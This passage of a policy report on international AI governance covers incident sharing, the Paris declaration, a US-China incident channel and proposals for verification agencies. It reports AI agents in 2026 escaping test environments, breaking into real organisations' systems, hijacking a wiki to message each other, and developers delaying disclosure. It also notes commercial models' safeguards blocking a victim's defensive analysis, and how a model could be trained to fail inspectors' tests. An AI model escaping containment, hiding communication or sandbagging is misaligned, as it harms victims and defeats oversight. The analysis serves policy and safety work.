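The co-chairs' summary of the meeting lists four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes them as covering AI's benefits and wider effects, the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights (especially children's), and the need for cooperation. None of them mentions loss of control, although the panel had just warned about it.

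The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. This could produce an agreed list of priorities, but nobody would be legally required to act on it.

### Has common evidence led to common action?

So far, shared scientific assessment has led mostly to a common agenda. Tanner and colleagues describe a July discussion in which participants saw different forums converging on the same risks, partly because of the two reports. But the EU still has powers over frontier models that the US federal government doesn't claim, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remained voluntary.

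It is early to judge the UN panel, whose report is only five months old. Political interest grew in the autumn, when the UN Security Council discussed frontier AI, but the escaped agents may have contributed more to that than any report.

Giving governments a bigger role in the text might not have changed much. They have that role in the IPCC, and the United States still left the Paris climate agreement. Evidence can show that a model is dangerous, but governments still have to agree on who should bear the burden of holding it back.

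### Are two panels better than one?

Having two panels causes little of the harm that divided rules can, because neither panel makes rules, so they can't give a company conflicting orders. But they compete for experts' time, and a government can quote whichever report suits it. To reduce the overlap, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced AI. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, several of which the UN panel covers.

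The UN panel and the Safety Report are too closely connected to catch each other's mistakes well. Bengio has a role in both, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for some of its main claims, including that governments may have to act before the evidence is clear. It may therefore repeat the Safety Report's mistakes, much as institutes that share testing software can all make the same error. Separate chairs and a published list of the two bodies' disagreements would help.

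Having a second panel also provides a backup. The Safety Report does not need the General Assembly's permission, so it could continue if the Assembly closed the UN panel in 2027. If Britain, whose AI institute helps run the Safety Report, stopped supporting it, the UN panel would still have its own staff and donors.

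## Sharing incidents and early warnings

A scientific panel may describe a danger months after it first appears, but a company with someone else's AI agent inside its computers needs to know within hours whose agent it is and how to stop it. In the summer of 2026, companies shared this kind of news mostly through blog posts, and some of it took months to arrive.

### The incidents of 2026

In the week of 13 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion by a group of AI agents that had worked through a weekend without human direction. When its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, the company had told law enforcement but still didn't know which model was used in the attack or whose it was.

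On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had escaped a test of their hacking skills and gone looking for its answers. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed strange activity, but by the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already started to contain the attack. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026).

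Hugging Face was one of several victims. A week after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's later technical report, which also mentions a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

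OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a security alert on 27 June, and the people on call when the alert came decided the test could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public notice, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own internal systems. If Hugging Face had known whom to call that week, OpenAI might have stopped its tests sooner.

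OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the reviewers had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. It told the public on 30 July.

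Anthropic therefore took about three months to discover the earliest case and three days to pass on the news. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay.

All three cases involved a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. About a week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, and Irregular linked this to the problem Anthropic had described. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests by Irregular. Google confirmed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

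Governments were also among the victims. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal held only aggregate data, and the government said the agent had seen no personal information. But OpenAI took nearly three months to tell Australia. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". Australia may have been responsible for some of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

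In another case, researchers with no connection to OpenAI or any government were the first to notice that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months. The agents had written about 18,000 posts on the wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, though its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

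In the cases where we know how the victims found out, they either caught the agents themselves or heard from the developer.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that covers incident reporting, testing and liability. The Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), and the French president's office published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The text contains no deadlines or penalties.

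The governments were those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The United States and China did not sign. Australia did not sign either, despite its experience in June. Nor did Google and Meta, whose models had both hacked other companies. Of the ten members of the Network of AI institutes, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

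In the first of the declaration's three parts, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would cover misalignment, loss of control and misuse, especially for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

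In the second part, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent testing. Each government therefore keeps its own standards, and no signatory can overrule another's. Developers also take on duties, such as disclosing known risks and being able to shut down the models they control, even during training.

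The third part covers incidents, early warnings and whistleblowers.

The verbs in the declaration matter a lot because "committing" to something is making a promise, even if no court can enforce it, while "recognizing" its importance is only expressing an opinion.

| Subject | What signatories commit or agree to do | What they only recognize or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Establish a common framework; strengthen technical cooperation | The role that the Network can play in making results comparable |
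| Publication | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format; create a public repository | What the repository contains, which "could" include test methods and results |
| Developers' duties | Disclose capabilities, limits and known risks; be able to shut down models they control; work on clear internal governance | The importance of constant monitoring and of protecting internal researchers; the danger of people removing a model's safeguards |
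| Outside testing of models | Support it "where appropriate" | Which models, which testers and how much access |
| Harm across borders | Nothing specific | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage |
| Incidents and alerts | Information sharing and early warning, in general terms | The value of common categories and timely reports, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
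| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure and confidential channels | Nothing |

The promises are weakest on incidents, although the summer's failures had made the need for such promises obvious. Suppose an OpenAI agent breaks into a Dutch government website. OpenAI and the Netherlands both signed the declaration, but it doesn't specify how soon OpenAI should warn the Dutch or which office it should call.

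The liability clause is weak as well. The governments recognize a need to protect people harmed by AI, including across borders, but they also want to give AI companies "legal certainty". They don't decide whether a Dutch victim could sue in a Dutch court, or who would pay.

The promise to whistleblowers is much firmer. Employees and others with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks could use the channels "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". This could produce early warnings, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehaving weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. However, most of the people who work on frontier models are in the United States, and a confidential office in Oslo can't stop an American company from firing an engineer who reports to it.

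### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China made a separate arrangement at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. Each government then published its own account of the agreement.

The White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to use a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The two countries would also hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.

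The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave few details. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the ministry also announced a communication mechanism for incidents and a dialogue in November, but it used the ordinary term, artificial intelligence. The difference probably doesn't matter much, because the White House applies its term to AI in general, but it could if an official later argued that a fault in an ordinary model wasn't an "SI incident".

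The White House didn't define "incident", which is a bigger problem. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A break-in at a health statistics portal might not meet that standard.

Michael Kratsios of the White House also set a limit on the talks, warning in a remark quoted by Stan that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident channel falls far short of global governance, since a government that receives a warning is free to ignore it.

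Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But he added that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI, and three days earlier his government had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese news outlet Caixin ran a headline that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

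It isn't clear whether the November dialogue took place. In a 24 November commentary for Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

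### Is it like the nuclear hotline?

Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, they used it to explain the movements of their warships, so that neither side would mistake these movements for an attack.

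The AI channel could be useful in a similar way. If AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese electricity company, its engineers would see a skilled attack coming from American computers, and their government might well conclude that the US military was behind it. A quick message could explain that a private test had gone wrong and that the American company was shutting it down.

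But the American government could send such a message only if it knew about the test. The US and Soviet governments controlled their own missiles, whereas private companies control most frontier models. Five days passed between Hugging Face's public notice and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. A hotline between governments would have helped little during those five days unless OpenAI had told Washington first. Such a hotline therefore depends on how well each country's companies report to their own government.

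When the hotline was set up in 1963, the two sides also had no list of what they had to report. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States and China have so far agreed on something like the hotline, but not on anything like the 1971 reporting requirement.

### What should count as an incident?

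A definition based on damage excludes most of what happened in 2026. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. He writes that California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. New York's law wasn't yet in force. California's definition is somewhat wider and also includes unauthorized transfers of a model's weights and some losses of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

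Booth quotes Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's law. Bores believes that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

Europe's reporting rules have a similar gap for misbehaviour that causes no obvious harm. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents on the German wiki stole nothing, but OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on them. A spokesperson wouldn't say when. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI believes the industry has no established standard for disclosing misalignment.

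The OECD defines an AI "incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a "hazard" as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The attack on Hugging Face was an incident, while an agent that gets out of its test environment and does nothing else is a hazard. The European Commission (2025) tried to align its draft reporting guidance with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". That guidance covers high-risk AI systems such as hiring software, however, and frontier models come under a separate duty.

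Aviation has long collected reports of both accidents and near misses. Investigators treat a near collision between two airliners as a serious incident even if no passenger notices, because the same causes could lead to a collision next time. AI developers have even more reason to report near misses, since thousands of copies of a model can share the same fault.

However, a very low reporting threshold would overwhelm officials with paperwork. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to fix the vulnerabilities. If every such case required an urgent report, officials would find it harder to spot the serious ones.

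One practical trigger for a report would be an AI agent getting into a computer system without the system owner's permission. This would cover Hugging Face, the Australian portal, and the companies that Claude, Gemini and Meta's model hacked. It would not cover an agent that reads public pages in an odd way, as OpenAI's agents did on the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Developers could report escapes that don't reach anyone else's systems in batches every few months.

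This trigger also doesn't depend on the model's motives. Anthropic considers its three cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because a misconfigured test gave the models internet access after they had been told they had none. That may well be right, but the victims needed a warning either way, and a rule that covered only misalignment would give every company a reason to argue that its own case was something else.

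### Who should report, and how fast?

Developers usually know the most, so most rules make them responsible for reporting incidents. The events of 2026 suggest that testers should have a duty to report too. Irregular ran tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta, and models from all three companies broke into real systems during those tests. A tester that had to warn every client as soon as it found a fault could protect several companies at once.

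Victims and outsiders also need somewhere to report. California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can submit confidential reports, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). The researchers who found the German wiki could have used a similar portal if it had been open to other countries and they had known about it.

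| Rules | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for the most urgent risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for advanced models | A cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice for advanced models | Serious harm | 15 days |
| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | A significant incident at an important organisation, such as a hospital | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a month for the final report |

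The cybersecurity law's approach seems the best of these for AI. On the first day, nobody knows exactly what happened, and a company that has to explain everything will wait until its lawyers are satisfied. A warning after 24 hours can be two sentences long. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack grew this way, from a preliminary statement in July to a technical report five weeks later.

But in California the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, so it never starts for a developer that doesn't check its records. At the time of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI didn't monitor models under evaluation by default, according to Booth's source at the company. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a duty to check test records within a set time. With a two-week limit, Anthropic could have found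 its April case by early May.

California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could provide warnings before anything goes wrong.

### Where should the warning go?

Anthropic notified the affected organisations before it told the public. This seems like the right order, because victims can use the warning to change their passwords and disconnect their machines.

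An incident report made to one government can easily fail to reach others. California law allows the state's emergency services office and attorney general to pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. If a company in San Francisco reported that its AI agent had gained access to an Australian hospital's computer systems, the state would have to rely on the federal government to tell Australia.

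A country could solve this by naming one office that receives foreign warnings at any hour. Each office would need only a list of the others and a shared form. All reports could instead go to one international body, which would notice sooner if the same fault appeared in five countries. But some governments would refuse to send sensitive reports to a body that their rivals belong to, so linked offices are probably easier to start with.

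Some of the parts already exist. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, where companies can voluntarily coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, discussed incident sharing at its summit in Évian that month, according to Tanner and colleagues.

### Could reports help attackers?

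Detailed warnings can help criminals as well as defenders, so the usual practice in cybersecurity is to tell the maker of the faulty software first and publish the details after it is fixed. OpenAI did this with the previously unknown flaws that its agents had used.

Incident reports could be shared in tiers, as Canada's institute proposed for test results. The victim and the software's maker need the most detail. Other governments mostly need to know which model was involved, what kind of system it reached and whether it is still active. The public can wait for a summary, as long as one is eventually published.

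California exempts its incident reports from public records requests, and companies may remove trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state's emergency services office will publish a report on the incidents. The incident reports themselves must give only the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it involved the use of a frontier model, so another developer could learn little from them about whether its own tests had the same fault.

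Too much caution can also hurt the victim. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access to its models. A good warning system would offer such access on the first day to any victim that could prove its identity.

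### Will companies tell the truth about themselves?

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who will sue it. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's announcement, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Other developers will have noticed that reporting an incident carries this legal risk.

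Suppose, for example, that reporting an incident would cost a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Keeping it secret would cost $40 million if the news got out, and there is a 20% chance of that. Secrecy then costs $8 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. If the cost of being caught rose to $60 million, secrecy would cost $12 million on average and reporting would be cheaper. A higher chance of discovery would have the same effect, which is another argument for protecting whistleblowers.

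Governments can also make it safer for people to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can do this in confidence through a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally doesn't fine people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system has collected reports since 1976. It works partly because NASA, rather than the regulator that issues the fines, reads the reports.

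Full protection would be too generous to an AI company, because a break-in at a hospital is usually more serious than a pilot's mistake, and victims should still be able to claim compensation. A narrower rule could stop regulators from treating the report itself as proof of fault, while leaving them free to investigate. The EU already does something similar. Under its reporting template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

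OpenAI's disclosure also helped others a lot. It led to Anthropic's review, which gave three organisations their first chance to learn that an AI had broken in. OpenAI itself gained little from this. Companies will report too rarely if the benefits mostly go to others, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

### What if a rival government lies?

A government could keep an AI incident secret. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 until detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the radiation two days later. Within months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

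A government could also lie, by describing a deliberate attack as an accident during a test or by inventing a frightening incident so that its rival slows down. Officials who expect such lies may distrust even a true warning.

These dangers are smaller when the incident reaches someone else's computers, because the victim has its own evidence. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack and could compare them with OpenAI's account. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese company's computers, Chinese engineers could check the American explanation against their own records. The two governments could therefore start with incidents that cross borders, and agree to say within a day whether one of their companies was responsible.

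An incident that stays inside a laboratory is much harder to check. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl, but a model that deceives its developers in Shanghai or San Francisco may leave no trace anywhere else. If outsiders could inspect the laboratory, the Chinese and American governments would not have to rely on each other's reports, but neither has agreed to anything close to that.

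## Proposals for an international agency with powers to verify

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for a body that could do some of this checking. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland had started their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks.
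2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing arrangements and "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

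The first request seems to be addressed to the wrong people, because a company can't make a test mandatory for its rivals. The third would change the most, but it's also the most cautious, since it calls for exploring an institution rather than creating one. The text published by the Finnish president's office doesn't define the thresholds or specify what states should do after they convene.

Counts of the signatories differ. The official announcement on the day of the launch, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gave 22 leaders from 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. The list stayed open, so it may have grown since.

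The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the signatories were proposing inspections that would mostly take place outside their own countries. They still had reason to ask for them. In June, for example, an American company's agent had broken into an Australian government portal.

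### The Security Council meeting

France had not signed the call, but it convened the UN Security Council meeting on AI two days later. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the international community must now regulate AI, which he compared to the atom, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei came closest to describing what an agency might do. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua reported that he also wanted systems for states to evaluate frontier models and verify that other states were keeping their commitments. The ban would be easy to sign, since most countries have already given up biological weapons by treaty. Verifying compliance would be much harder, because much of the knowledge a model uses to help with vaccine research also applies to biological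 weapons.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yoshua Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control, and asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

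Clément Delangue of Hugging Face disagreed with part of this. He thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI and a requirement that companies share full records of what their agents do. An agency that restricted who could have powerful models might make that asymmetry worse.

The two governments that matter most gave very different answers. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". President Trump had rejected any international scheme the day before. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), China called for shared global governance, but its ambassador, Fu Cong, also warned against technology cliques that force other countries to take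 sides. He said all countries should be free to choose their own AI technology. These statements don't make clear whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree on common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). All six absent powers belong to the G20, which is probably its main attraction as a forum.

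On 30 November, Burnham named the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact" and set out four principles for it. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, and the technology must serve good ends and stay out of the wrong hands.

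The third principle amounts to verification. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told a committee of MPs that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". A resident inspector would see far more than one who visits twice a year. But Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Inspections would be of little use to a foreign government if the company could redact the findings.

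The G20 is good at bringing rivals together, but it struggles to bind them because it has no treaty or permanent staff. It also works by consensus, so the United States could block the Compact or remove its substance. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, ministers agreed on principles that favour existing sector rules and reserve new regulation for novel problems, according to Prokerala's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). At the same meeting, a Chinese vice-minister, Jiang Chenghua, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI standards, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

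Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids writing a law that a later agreement makes obsolete, but it also means asking other countries to accept checks that Britain doesn't yet require at home.

### Four kinds of institution

"An international agency for AI" can mean very different things. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the proposals into four kinds:

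- A commission would help experts agree on the facts about AI's opportunities and risks. The UN scientific panel now does much of this.
- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor whether they comply.
- A collaborative would develop or buy advanced AI and spread access to it, especially in poorer countries.
- A safety project would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models.

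The September call is for the second kind. Ho and colleagues recognise that the types can conflict, because a body that spreads access to powerful AI may also spread the means of misuse. Most of the disagreement since 2023 has been about how much authority a governance organisation should have.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The mildest design with real consequences is the International AI Organization proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It would certify countries rather than inspect companies.

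Under this plan, the international organisation would examine whether the United States had adequate rules for models like Heron and a regulator able to enforce them, and would certify the country if it did. The organisation would not inspect Heron's developer directly.

A country without a certificate could lose trade. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so that a country couldn't keep its certificate while trading freely with an uncertified one. Non-members would face the same restrictions as members that failed certification.

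One model for these proposals is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members and decides by consensus. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, including non-members, and banks then treat customers from those countries with suspicion. Many governments have changed their laws to get off a list, although the task force can't order them to.

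The same pressure would work well on a small country that wanted to host an unregulated data centre, but it is much less likely to work on the United States. Few countries could afford to stop importing American goods made with the help of AI, and within a few years nearly everything America sells may be made that way. The plan also leaves out military AI.

### An inspectorate on the model of the IAEA

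The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In May 2023, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need something similar for the most powerful AI. The agency they proposed would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies deploy a model. It would leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

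Heron's developer would meet inspectors under this design. A company that trained only small models would not.

The post left open who would vote. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors takes most decisions by simple majority. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the state to the UN Security Council. An AI agency with the same rules could find the United States or China in breach by a majority vote, but either country could then veto any penalty in the Security Council.

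A non-member would face no inspections, so the agency would have to offer states a reason to join. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear medicine and power. An AI agency could offer chips or access to the best models.

### Building AI together

Some people would rather have governments build advanced AI jointly than police the companies that build it. They often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where each member state has one vote on its governing council.

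A laboratory like CERN has no power over anyone else. If governments set one up for AI safety research, like the fourth type in Ho and colleagues' list, Heron's developer could ignore it. Ho and colleagues also worry that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work matters most, and that companies would hesitate to share their models with it.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They propose a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other advanced AI development in their territory but still allow narrower AI. Inspectors would therefore have to check everywhere except declared narrow projects to make sure that nobody was developing advanced AI outside the consortium.

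A monopoly would end the race between developers, but its mistakes would be harder to notice with no other developer to compare it with. The voting rule would also matter a great deal. Intelsat, the international satellite consortium founded in 1964, linked votes to investment, and the United States began with about 61% of them. The United States might accept such a share in an AI consortium, but China almost certainly wouldn't. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside political feasibility and the detailed rules for enforcing the ban, which are where the plan is most likely to fail.

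### A treaty to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to be disastrous if anyone builds it soon.

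The draft limits training by counting arithmetic operations. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need to be declared and monitored. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, roughly 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the rules easier to evade.

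Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, would have to be in a monitored site. The reason for such a low number is easy to work out. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. A data centre with 100,000 would need about seven hours.

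Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, members could take "protective actions" against any state, including a non-member, if there were credible evidence that it was heading for superintelligence. They would start with measures such as trade restrictions, but could sabotage or destroy the hardware as a last resort. The threat would have to be credible to work, and carrying it out against a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that arms control is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

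| Design | What inspectors examine | Who decides | After a breach | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A country's laws and regulators | Not fixed; one model works by consensus | Loss of certificate, then trade bans | Treated as uncertified |
| Inspectorate | Projects above a threshold | A board of states, if it copies the IAEA | Report to the Security Council | Not inspected; miss the benefits |
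| Joint research laboratory | Nothing outside the laboratory | One vote per member, if it copies CERN | Little beyond exclusion | Unaffected |
| Single developer | Everyone else's large projects | Not fixed; votes could follow investment | Members shut down the rival project | Main weakness, since the ban binds only members |
| Treaty to stop | Chips, large training runs and some research | A coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, with force as a last resort | Face the same measures |

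### What inspectors could check

Every proposal except the ordinary research laboratory depends on someone being able to check whether a promise has been kept. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size without outside tests, China would want to know that Heron's developer wasn't secretly training a larger one.

Each country could begin by listing its large data centres, and others could check the list against satellite pictures and electricity records. A site with 100,000 H100 chips is difficult to hide because it uses about 150 megawatts and needs a lot of cooling. Two servers with 16 chips in total use only about 20 kilowatts, no more than a few electric ovens. A company could also spread one training run over many small sites, although slow connections between them would delay the training. Satellite pictures also can't show whether a data centre is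 being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

**Chip records.** Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so an agency could register each chip at the factory and require its owner to report every sale. The register would miss chips made before it started, and the agency would also have to deal with smuggling. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China in 2024 despite American export controls, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a tenth of those 140,000 chips were as fast as an H100 and ended up in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

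An on-site inspector can count chips but can't see what they were used for earlier. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and that developers keep a record of every large training run. To detect secret runs, inspectors would later take a sample of chips and check that each snapshot matched a declared run, repeating small parts of the training if necessary.

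They wouldn't need to check many chips. If a secret project had used 1% of the chips on a site, and each check were conclusive, the chance of catching it with *n* random checks would be

1 − 0.99*ⁿ*.

That chance of detection is about 63% if inspectors sample 100 chips and 95% if they sample 300, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. The calculation is much less reassuring if the secret project used other chips in an undeclared building.

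**Test results.** Inspectors could also test the finished model, because size is a poor guide to danger. A small model with good tools may be better at hacking than a large one without them. Tests have all the weaknesses that the institutes found, and inspection adds another, because a company facing a limit wants a low score instead of the usual high one. It could give the inspectors a weakened copy of Heron, or train Heron to fail certain tasks. The inspectors would need to confirm that the model they tested was the one running in the data centre.

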